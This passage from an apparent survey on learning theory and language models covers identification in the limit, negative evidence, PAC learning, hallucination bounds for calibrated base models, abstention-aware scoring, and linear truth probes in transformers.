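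Random falsehoods can be more useful than arbitrary ones. Jain and Kinber construct worlds in which all but finitely many falsehoods share a subject, whose number encodes a description of the world. Arbitrary falsehoods might all be exceptions, but a random falsehood reveals the subject with probability 1 if we idealise randomness so that any finite set of exceptions has probability zero.

### Correcting the learner's guesses

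Parents and teachers usually correct mistakes as they occur. In Jain and Kinber's model, the teacher names a falsehood whenever the learner's guess contains one. The learner can then identify any family for which a program can check whether a given statement is true in a given world. It guesses the first world that fits, and the teacher corrects each guess that is too broad once. In the one-falsehood family it first guesses W0. The teacher either says nothing or names the false statement, so the learner changes its mind at most once.

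Corrections can speed up learning even when a text alone would be enough. Without W0, a learner can identify the one-falsehood family from text, but it may have to change its mind any number of times. With corrections, one change is still enough. For some families, corrections also save changes compared with an informant, with at most 9 needed instead of up to 1,022.

It also matters which falsehood the teacher names. Suppose a bus runs every day from day 0 and either stops for good after some day or never stops. The learner first guesses that it never stops. If the teacher always names the first day without a bus, the learner knows the answer after one correction. If the teacher may name any day without a bus, there is no limit on how many times the learner may have to change its guess.

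To say nothing about a guess, this teacher must know that an infinite set of statements contains no falsehood, which a detector cannot determine from text. But Jain and Kinber report that a less capable teacher is enough if every world has infinitely many truths. At each step, the less capable teacher looks for falsehoods only among the finitely many statements that come before the highest-numbered one in the text so far. In W7, it objects to W0 once the text has included a statement numbered higher than s7.

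Jain and Kinber (2008), in *Language Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, show that some families are identifiable from an informant but not from a text with corrections. For these families, no single program can check which statements are true in which world.

### Knowing that the output is true

A learner with negative evidence may still be unable to tell that it has succeeded. Mansouri and colleagues study generators that output an infinite set of statements and must eventually certify that all of them are true. A generator may certify its statements only if they all belong to the closure of the evidence, which is the set of statements true in every world that fits the evidence. With a text alone, certification is possible exactly when each world has a finite set of truths such that all worlds containing that set share infinitely many truths.

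The one-falsehood family fails this condition, with or without W0, because the closure of a text's examples contains only those examples. If the generator may query one statement at each step, it can issue a certificate in W7. It eventually queries s7 and receives the answer "false", which establishes that all the other statements are true. In W0 it can never issue a certificate, because no finite number of "true" answers rules out a falsehood further down the list. Similarly, a person who checks a model's claims one by one and finds no errors cannot rule out an error among the claims not yet checked.

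### Evidence that names no falsehood

Some evidence rules out broad guesses without labelling any particular statement false. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, the learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one statement in each pair is true, but not which one. Every true statement eventually appears in some pair. In the one-falsehood family without W0, every pair must contain the false statement. After seeing {s3, s7}, the learner therefore knows that every statement except s3 and s7 is true. If the next pair is {s7, s9}, the learner can identify s7 as the false statement.

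Errors also do less harm in these pairs than in a text, where a single false statement can make all the Wn indistinguishable. The learner can count how many pairs omit each statement. Only mistaken pairs add to the count for the false statement, so it stops growing if there are finitely many of them, while the count for every other statement grows forever.

For other families, pairs can contain no information. For example, exactly one of "raven 7 is black" and "raven 7 is not black" is true in every world, so this pair doesn't rule out any world. In human feedback, by contrast, people indicate which of two answers they think is better. If exactly one answer is true and people prefer it, the comparison labels both answers correctly. But if both are false, people may still prefer one, and training then makes a false answer more likely.

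A single bit can be enough if it carries the right information about the actual world. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* points out that if a family splits into several identifiable families, we can mark every example with a colour that shows which of them contains the actual world. For the one-falsehood family, every statement could be blue in W0 and red in all the other worlds. A red statement shows that there is a falsehood, which the learner can then find from the text alone.

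In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) use more detailed annotations, the records of a machine's steps described earlier. With perfect records, a learner can identify any set whose membership some program can decide, because the records gradually reveal how the machine works and so which strings it would reject. When the records are incomplete and an adversary may corrupt them, the number of errors a learner can tolerate depends on the type of machine.

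Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, use annotations that are closer to what a language model provides. For each initial part of a valid string, the labels show whether the string could end there and which symbols could come next in some valid string. Suppose the valid strings are those that contain only 1s, and the learner is considering the broader guess that all strings of 0s and 1s are valid. No valid string contradicts this guess. But a label that says 0 can't come next rules out infinitely many strings at once. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that such labels are enough to distinguish any two languages that finite automata recognise. (A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states.)

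Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all finite automata from examples with these labels, even though the examples contain enough information. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore let the learner query a language model, both to check whether the model could produce a given string and to have it continue a string the learner has begun. They tested the method on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on eleven simple formal languages. When a model had learned its language imperfectly, the automaton extracted from it revealed strings that the model handled incorrectly.

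They could recognise these errors because they knew the correct language. The labels show what a model might produce, which may be false. If a model allows "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", its label for that continuation is wrong. A learner that relies on such labels will reproduce the model's errors.

### When some truths are harmful

Examples of what to avoid do not always make a task easier. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) considers a set H of harmful statements, which may overlap with K. A statement giving someone's home address, for instance, may be true but harmful. The learner eventually sees every member of K and every member of H, each labelled with the set it comes from. It must produce new statements that are in K but not in H. If only finitely many such statements exist, it must eventually stop producing statements.

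They prove that no method can do this in general, because it is at least as hard as identification from text. The examples of H are less informative than an informant's labels, because a statement outside both K and H never appears. The examples of K are also less useful than usual, because any of them may later appear as a member of H.

The requirement to fall silent is enough to make the task impossible, even when we know that every statement is true. Suppose the statements are arranged in endless columns, and either only the first i columns are harmful, for some i, or all of them are. The adversary presents only column 1 as harmful until the generator produces a statement, then adds column 2 until it produces another, and so on. If the generator stays silent forever at some stage, it fails because the remaining columns are safe. Otherwise, all the columns turn out to be harmful, and the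 generator fails because it never stops producing statements.

If K is known and every candidate for H leaves infinitely many safe truths, the task is easy. The generator can take the first candidate for H that fits the examples and avoid everything in it. The candidate may be too broad, and the generator can never detect this from the text, but the error only makes the generator more cautious than necessary.

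### Verdicts from a proof checker

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It can label any number of proofs without human raters. If a model outputs a statement with a proof, the checker can judge that output immediately. To judge everything the model might output, a detector can go through the proofs one by one and report an error as soon as the checker rejects one. Karbasi and colleagues use the same method with an informant, but their detector has to wait for someone to label a falsehood.

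But a statement may still be true when the checker rejects a proof of it, since another proof may succeed. Labelling the statement false requires a proof of its negation. In a decidable theory such as Presburger arithmetic, a program can label every sentence this way. In Peano arithmetic, the independent sentences never receive a label, and no program can determine in general which ones they are. A checker therefore provides an informant for correct proofs, but not always for true statements.

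The verdict also applies only to the formal statement. If a model mistranslates a question into formal language and proves the resulting statement, the checker will accept the proof even though it does not answer the question. Labels for statements that do not follow from axioms, such as "raven 7 is black", have to come from observation.

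## Random examples, finite samples and errors of base models

The adversaries in the earlier proofs arrange a text to defeat a particular learner. Nobody writes a corpus for that purpose, so the proofs may be too pessimistic about language models. Suppose instead that a source draws statements independently from a distribution that gives every truth positive probability and every falsehood zero. With probability 1, every truth eventually appears, so the sequence is still a text. But the learner can now also use how probable its evidence would be in each candidate world.

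### When absence is evidence

A statement's absence is evidence against it if the learner knows a minimum frequency with which it would appear if it were true. If a true s7 has a probability of at least 0.01 on each draw, the chance that it is missing from 500 draws is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Without a known minimum, the learner can conclude nothing from its absence, since a true statement with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly be missing too.

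At most 100 statements can each have a probability of 0.01, so for the whole one-falsehood family the lower bound on their probabilities must shrink along the list. Suppose each true sn has a probability of at least 1/(2n²). The learner can set a waiting time of 2n²(n + 5) draws for sn. At each step it guesses that the first statement still missing after its waiting time is false. If there is none, it guesses W0.

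The chance that a true sn has not appeared by the end of its waiting time is at most e^−(n+5), and these chances sum to less than 0.4% over the whole list. In W0, the learner will therefore probably never call a true statement false. If it does, the statement eventually appears, and with probability 1 the learner makes only finitely many such errors. In W7, the learner settles on W7 once the waiting time for s7 is over and any earlier statements that were late have appeared. It therefore identifies every world in the family, including W0, with probability 1. No learner can identify the whole family from arbitrary texts. The waiting time is 1,176 draws for s7 but about two billion for s1,000.

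Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, prove the general result that their learner succeeds with probability 1 on any family for which a program can check which statements are true in which world and compute a lower bound on the probability of each statement in each world. The learner can also succeed knowing less, such as only the order of the probabilities. For example, if each raven on the list is at least as likely to come up as the next one, the chance that s8 appears ten times before s7 appears at all is at most 1 in 1,024.

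Prinz suggested that children treat failed predictions as evidence. Johnson showed that this approach fails on arbitrary texts. It works under these conditions, but nobody knows such minimum frequencies for ordinary writing.

### How broad guesses lose probability

A learner can also compare worlds by how probable each makes the examples. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, did this with probabilistic grammars, which assign a probability to each choice made in building a sentence, and so to each sentence. The learner starts with a probability for each grammar on its list, multiplies it by the probability of the examples under that grammar, and guesses the grammar with the highest product.

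Horning compares two grammars on ten strings made of the letters a and b, 32 letters in all. The first grammar allows every string and has four equally likely choices at each letter, so it gives the sample a probability of 4^−32. The second is narrower and has three choices at each letter, which gives 3^−32, about 10,000 times as much. The broad grammar is simpler, and Horning's starting probabilities favour it by a factor of 256, but the narrow one still ends up roughly 40 times as probable. The broad grammar is less probable, even though it allows all ten strings, because it spreads its probability over many strings that did not appear.

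The list of grammars is infinite, but the learner can stop its search. It takes the first grammar that fits the examples and multiplies that grammar's starting probability by the probability it gives the examples. The learner can then ignore every grammar whose starting probability is lower than this product, since multiplying by the probability of the examples cannot raise it. Horning proves that the chance of a wrong guess falls to zero as the examples accumulate. Inaccurate starting probabilities only delay success, as long as the right grammar's is above zero.

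Horning singles out one assumption as really strong, namely that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. He thought it almost certainly valid for photographs of particle tracks and perhaps a good approximation for speech. The learner also needs to know the exact probabilities that go with each grammar. In the one-falsehood family, this would mean knowing, for example, that the statements in W0 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that W7 has the same probabilities with s7 removed and the others scaled up so that they sum to 1. Each draw other than s7 then favours W7 over W0 by a factor of 128/127. After 1,000 such draws the factor is about 2,500, but a single appearance of s7 rules out W7.

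Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, replace the list of grammars with a much weaker assumption, that some program fed with coin tosses generates the corpus. The coin tosses represent everything unpredictable, such as the weather that people talk about. The learner is Solomonoff's predictor, and the expected total of its squared prediction errors is finite, even over an endless corpus. A learner that kept reserving 1% of its probability for continuations that never came would add at least 0.0001 to this total each time, so the total would grow without limit. The ideal learner must therefore give up guesses that are too broad, even though it never receives a correction.

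Chater and Vitányi conclude that their learner can learn to judge which sentences are grammatical and can continue a conversation plausibly. But no program can carry out the learner's calculations, the results put no limit on the amount of data it needs, and the result about judgements assumes that the corpus contains no ungrammatical sentences. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects to using this work as an answer to Gold. Chater and Vitányi's learner can handle more languages because it has to succeed on fewer presentations, and even this restriction does not make it feasible to learn every computable language.

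Even an ideal predictor of what people write would also predict their false beliefs.

### When chance makes no difference

Random examples helped in these cases because the learner knew something about the probabilities. In a 1988 report, Dana Angluin considered a learner that knows only that every truth has a positive probability. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, she proved that random examples then make no further families identifiable. If a family is not identifiable from text, every learner has some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/3, it fails to settle on the actual world. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthen this by showing that the learner guesses a wrong world infinitely often, also with probability at least 1/3.

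On the one-falsehood family, rare statements can replace the adversary. We start with a distribution that gives every statement except s1 a positive probability. The learner must succeed in W1, so after some number of draws, say 1,000, it will very probably guess W1. We then make s1 true with a probability of one in a million, so that it probably won't appear in those 1,000 draws. Next we take a later statement that is already rare, leave it out until the learner would very probably call it false, and then restore it with an even smaller probability. If we keep doing this, every statement ends up with a positive probability. The actual world is therefore W0, but the learner is likely to call one true statement after another false.

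Angluin's report also covers the favourable case, in which the distribution comes from a list that a program can compute. Rossmanith (1999) makes the same contrast in *Learning from Random Text*. Every set whose members a program can list is identifiable if the distribution for each world is fixed in advance, but the theory stays close to Gold's if the learner must succeed on every distribution. Randomness alone therefore helps a learner little if it does not know how the source chooses among truths.

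Kalavasis and colleagues also study how quickly the chance of failure falls as the sample grows. For families that meet Angluin's condition, the chance of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially. For other families, no learner can make it fall to zero on every distribution, however slowly. Generation is again easier, because the chance that a generator could still produce a falsehood can fall exponentially for every countable family.

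Kalavasis and colleagues get the fast rate for identification by splitting the sample into batches, running an ordinary learner on each and taking a vote. If each batch has a one in four chance of giving the wrong world, the chance that at least half of 100 batches do so is less than four in a million. The batches must be large enough for the learner to have settled, but the learner gets no feedback from which to work out that size. The batches therefore grow slowly with the sample, which makes the rate only almost exponential. Voting would turn any learner whose chance of a wrong guess converged to a limit below one half into one that identifies the world. Identification is impossible on the one-falsehood family, so no learner can guarantee a limit below one half there.

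The constants in these rates depend on the distribution. If one statement has all but a millionth of the probability, a million draws will include only about one other statement. Someone who does not know the distribution cannot calculate how many examples are enough.

### A fixed number of examples

Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory, now called PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), sets the number of examples in advance. The learner might need a 95% chance of finding a rule that misjudges at most 5% of statements, weighted by how often they come up. The same number of examples must be enough for every distribution of statements. Valiant showed that some kinds of rule can be learned in this sense from true examples alone.

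Errors on falsehoods must count too, even though the learner never sees a falsehood, because otherwise calling everything true would be a perfect strategy. A cautious learner can guess the smallest world that contains all its examples. Its error is then *one-sided*, meaning that it may reject some truths but never accepts a falsehood.

Suppose a substance is liquid between two unknown temperatures, and the examples are random temperatures at which it is liquid. The learner guesses the interval from the lowest example to the highest. This guess always lies inside the true interval, so it can miss only a strip at each end. For a strip that contains 2.5% of the examples' probability, the chance that all of m examples miss it is 0.975^m. With 148 examples, the chance that they all miss at least one of the two strips is below 5%, so with at least 95% probability the learner rejects no more than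 5% of the true cases.

The method works because there is always a smallest interval that fits. B. K. Natarajan showed in 1987 that learning of this kind, with one-sided error and guesses taken from the family, requires the family to be *closed under intersection*. That is, for any two worlds in the family, the statements true in both must be exactly the truths of some world in the family. The overlap of two intervals is an interval, but no world in the one-falsehood family contains exactly the statements that W3 and W7 share.

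Allowing the learner to guess sets outside the family does not help here. Suppose the list has a million statements, the false one makes up half of all draws, and the true ones share the other half equally. The learner receives 1,000 true examples and cannot tell the false statement from the true ones it has not seen. If it accepts every unseen statement, it accepts the false one and errs on half of all draws. If it rejects them all, it errs on nearly all the true draws, which is almost half of the total. Accepting some of them does no better on average, and no fixed number of examples is enough for lists of every length. Labels make the problem easy, because one labelled draw of the false statement identifies it, and the chance that ten random draws all miss it is 1 in 1,024.

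*Unlabelled* examples, drawn from all statements without marking which are true and which are false, can also solve the problem. In a sample of 20, the false statement will appear about ten times, and hardly any other will appear twice. A statement that common in the unlabelled sample but absent from 1,000 confirmed truths is almost certainly false.

This reasoning assumes that the confirmed truths are a random selection of the truths in the unlabelled sample. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto built a practical method on this assumption in 2008. If annotators confirm 20% of all truths, whatever their content, and have confirmed 10% of statements of a certain kind, then half of that kind are true. But if annotators confirm only 10% of truths, all statements of that kind may be true. The data do not show which rate is right, so it must come from another source, such as a group of statements already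 known to be true. The assumption is doubtful because writers are more likely to record a surprising truth than a dull one.

### Why error-free training data still leaves errors

The results so far concern learners designed to find out what is true. A base model is instead trained to match the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that this training leads to false outputs even if every training statement is true.

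They compare the model's task with a test that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the test come from the training distribution and are valid, and half are errors, with every plausible error equally likely. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any base model can serve as one, since it gives each statement a probability. The classifier accepts a statement if this probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If m is the share of the test that it gets wrong, then

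error rate of the model ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements. The *calibration gap* δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the set of all accepted statements.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, and the model produces each accepted error with probability greater than 1/E. The model therefore produces accepted errors at a rate at least twice their contribution to m.

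The classifier may also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements have total probability r in the training distribution. Half of the test examples come from that distribution, so these rejections contribute r/2 to m. The model produces rejected statements with probability at least r − δ. At most V of these statements are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements account for at most V/E of this probability. The rest, at least r − δ − V/E, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

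For example, suppose 80% of birthday questions concern people whose birthdays the model has learned, and the other 20% concern people absent from its training data. If all dates are equally common, a model that always answers can do no better for an absent person than to give each date a probability of 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, which is more than 1/365. The classifier therefore rejects every date for an absent person, including the right one. It judges the known people correctly. The rejected right dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so m is 10%.

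Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The gap δ is zero, because the accepted answers have a probability of 80% under both distributions. The model's error rate must therefore be at least about 19.5%. The actual rate is about 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right by luck.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, producing true statements was easier than judging them, because the generator could keep to safe subjects. For a base model, producing them is at least as hard as judging them. The model has to match the training text, so it must discuss unfamiliar people as often as that text does, and it must answer prompts that someone else has chosen.

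The bound applies whatever makes the classifier fail, including causes other than missing information. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that predicts each word from the two before it and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must be wrong at least half the time, regardless of how much training data it has. In another of their examples, a model has to decrypt messages without the key. If the encryption is secure, the model cannot distinguish correct decryptions from incorrect ones, however many correct examples its training data contains.

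### Facts that appear only once

We assumed that 20% of questions are about people absent from the training data, but we can estimate this share from the data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million are about someone whom no other statement mentions. If we pick one of the 100 million at random and imagine that it arrived last, there is a 20% chance that its subject had not appeared before. The next statement from the same source therefore has almost the same chance of being about a new person.

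Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They proved that, for facts without any pattern, the error rate of a calibrated model is at least close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues derive this result from their test and extend it to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples and s the share that appear once, the following holds for birthdays with a probability of at least 99%:

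error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million examples and s = 20%, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves a bound of about 18% minus the gap. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and gives no information. For large samples, the bound is close to the best possible, because a model that memorises every birthday it reads and otherwise picks a date at random is calibrated and has an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

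In this result, the model's errors concern people it has never read about. The facts that appear once in the training text only indicate how common such people are, and the model may have memorised all of those facts. The estimate assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask more often about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

### Is calibration a fair assumption?

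A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, this model has a calibration gap of 1, so the bound is not useful for it. The argument that base models make errors therefore depends on the claim that pretraining keeps the gap small.

Kalai and colleagues derive this claim from the *cross-entropy*, the quantity that pretraining minimises. It is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gives to each example. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities so that they still sum to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the cross-entropy initially changes at a rate of magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in the right direction lowers the cross-entropy, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

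This is a good reason to expect a small gap in any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment. A small gap is a weak condition, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it. The measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce are narrower than the claim. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but they cover only multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, not statements the model composed itself.

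Developers also don't have to keep a model calibrated to its corpus. Miao and Kearns tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using simple word-prediction models and small neural networks. Errors rose with the share of facts that appeared once, as the theory predicts. When they deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, errors fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy. The theorem is therefore best understood as applying to a particular training objective. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to the rest.

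### Guessing, abstaining and looking things up

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and any other response, including "I don't know", earns none, a guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

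They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer is right with probability c then expects c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) points, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering. (For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of three points, but the paper gives two.) Stating the threshold in the question lets one model do well at every threshold, because it can adjust how readily it answers, which it couldn't do if the penalty were hidden.

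OpenAI's companion article shows how much the scoring matters by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the older model would score −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4. Error rate alone can mislead in the opposite way, since a model that never answers has an error rate of zero.

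Retrieval, in which a model searches documents before it answers, can supply facts missing from its training data, but only if someone has written them down and the search finds them. When the search fails, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Retrieval also does little to prevent miscalculations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", although the question contains all the necessary information. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out letter by letter, counted correctly.

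Published hallucination rates often mix such cases together. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They suggest counting expressions of uncertainty separately, then testing whether each confident error can be corrected by rewording the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings. If one of these changes produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact but did not use it. If none does, they call the error a *confabulation*.

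The bound based on facts that appear once concerns information that the model never received, so at most it explains confabulations. Errors that disappear when the question is reworded need another explanation. Kim and colleagues used this distinction to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model already expressed doubt. The methods for reducing hallucinations worked much better on errors that rewording could correct than on confabulations, which were the hardest to correct even with external information.

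## What trained language models learn about truth from text

Because a model can have access to a fact without using it, researchers have looked inside models for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. They feed a model statements of both kinds, record its *activations* (the numbers the network computes at each layer), and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell them apart. A *linear* probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it passes a threshold. Such probes often work well. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports one for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, that separates true statements from altered ones with over 95% accuracy.

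The probe learns from labels that the researchers supply. The model's training text had no such labels, so it is not obvious why predicting that text should lead a model to separate true statements from false ones.

### Why it pays to recognise a falsehood

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that false statements tend to occur together. If a page says the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be false. A model that classifies the first claim as false can predict the second one better. To test this, they made artificial data in which true and false statements do not differ in style or subject.

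Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer. One might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has exactly one right answer. With probability ρ, the *true-example rate*, both answers in an example are right. Otherwise both are random picks from all answers.

Suppose ρ is one half and the list of answers is very long. A model that ignores the first answer can do no better than give "British" a probability of about one half every time. A model that checks the first answer against what it has memorised can give "British" a probability near 1 after "Paris", and spread its probability over the whole list after "Rome". On average, this lowers its loss on the last token by

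H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all of them are. Training on a corpus without falsehoods therefore doesn't reward a model for tracking truth.

The experiments used small transformers. Most had a single layer and were trained on data covering 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. The models memorised the right answers within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, but they still gave "British" as much probability after "Rome" as after "Paris". After about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the models began to give the right answer less probability when it followed a false one.

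Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a simplified version of the model does this. When it reaches the second subject, it combines signals from all the tokens so far. "Capital of France" contributes a signal for the memorised answer, "Paris", and the answer that actually appears contributes a negative signal for itself. These two signals cancel if that answer is "Paris", but both remain if it is "Rome". The network then rescales the total to a standard length. After a cancellation the total is smaller, so rescaling makes the signal for "British" stronger and the prediction is confident. After "Rome", the leftover signal for "Paris" competes with the signal for "British". They prove that no linear probe could separate the two cases in this model without the rescaling.

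The model compares a statement with its memory, and "true" in these experiments means the most common answer in the training data. If nearly all the examples gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would treat "Canberra" as the error. The mechanism also needs a memorised answer, so it cannot classify a claim about a raven that the text never mentions.

### When every training statement is true

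When every training example is true, the data resembles one of Gold's texts. This case is easy in theory, because each true answer rules out all the others. Trained models may still fail to use this information, and whether they use it here depends on which parts of the model are trained.

*Attention* is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In the simplified model, attention is fixed so that every token contributes equally. Ravfogel and colleagues found that this model, trained only on true examples, still separates true from false, and that its predictions are less confident after a false answer. Fixed attention mixes the first pair into the prediction of the last token, where "Paris" would compete with "British". The model therefore learns to cancel "Paris" out, and a false answer disrupts the cancellation.

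When training can also adjust attention, the model has a simpler solution. In purely true data, the first pair carries no information about the last answer, so the model learns to attend only to the second subject. It then predicts "British" whatever came before, and no probe can find a difference between true and false contexts. A calculation for a simplified case shows that the first training step already shifts attention toward the second subject. Yet one false example in a thousand was enough for the separation to appear, although it took longer, and the calculation does not explain why so few are enough.

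This data contains the information the learner needs, unlike a text for the one-falsehood family. The model uses some of that information, since it gives "Rome" almost no probability as the capital of France. But it does not react once "Rome" has appeared, because nothing in its training rewarded it for reacting.

### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The argument depends on falsehoods occurring together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 articles, which they describe as news, where annotators had judged whether each event mentioned was real. Of about 71,000 mentions with a definite judgement, 2.09% were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. So if one mention in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from about 2% to about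 4%.

These figures show only that denials cluster, because this type of annotation labels how the text presents an event. In "the army did not attack", the attack is labeled certain-false, although the sentence may well be true. False claims plausibly cluster too, as on pages about a moon-landing hoax, but showing that would need a different measurement.

Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of ordinary sentences that were either both true or both false. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the average difference between its activations for true and false statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that simply continues any pattern in its prompt might also follow false sentences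 with another false one.

The developers of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, released versions from throughout its training, so researchers can look for the phases there too. The model completed 24% of a set of facts correctly after 3,000 training steps and 87.5% at the end. Over the same period, the chance that a probe ranked a random true context above a random false one rose from 59% to 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The two abilities grew together, with no sudden jump, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling produced the separation in this model.

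### Errors that follow a rule

The false answers in these artificial examples were random, but many real falsehoods are not. A popular myth leads people to give the same wrong answer every time, and a mistaken theory produces wrong answers that agree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random errors with consistent ones by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

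Most studies of this kind test whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This test favors the correct solution when errors vary. Suppose half the training solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison. Krestnikov instead divides the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. The same model then scores exactly 50%.

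With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. The usual comparison gave 87.4% for the same model, which greatly exaggerates its preference for correct solutions. Smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, scored below 50%, partly because they assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training. When the errors followed one rule, no model favoured the correct solutions. The scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% and came closer to 50% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long.

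Larger models, tested on new problems, gave the same pattern:

| Errors in the training data | Score, 474 million parameters | Score, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Size of the error depends on one digit of the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

In the last row, a model can learn to predict which wrong answer will appear from a single digit. A score below 50% does not mean that the model gives that answer a higher probability than the correct one. When the comparison was limited to the correct answer and the wrong one determined by the digit, the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 65% of the probability. Krestnikov could not determine whether the low scores reflect a shift towards the false system or only less confidence in the true one.

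One false rule did lose out. It changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and the correct solutions scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it would be too strong to say that models never filter out consistent errors. But in every other test with a single rule they did not, including one on Wikipedia paragraphs where the same replacements ran through the whole text, with "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". And when errors from a false rule outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. (With only one wrong answer per problem, this comparison is fair.)

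### What is true and what sounds true

A model may also learn a concept that resembles truth but differs from it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on published intermediate checkpoints of two model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The prompt contained obviously true or false statements, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each with the correct label. The model then had to label either a common misconception or a true statement that sounds false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

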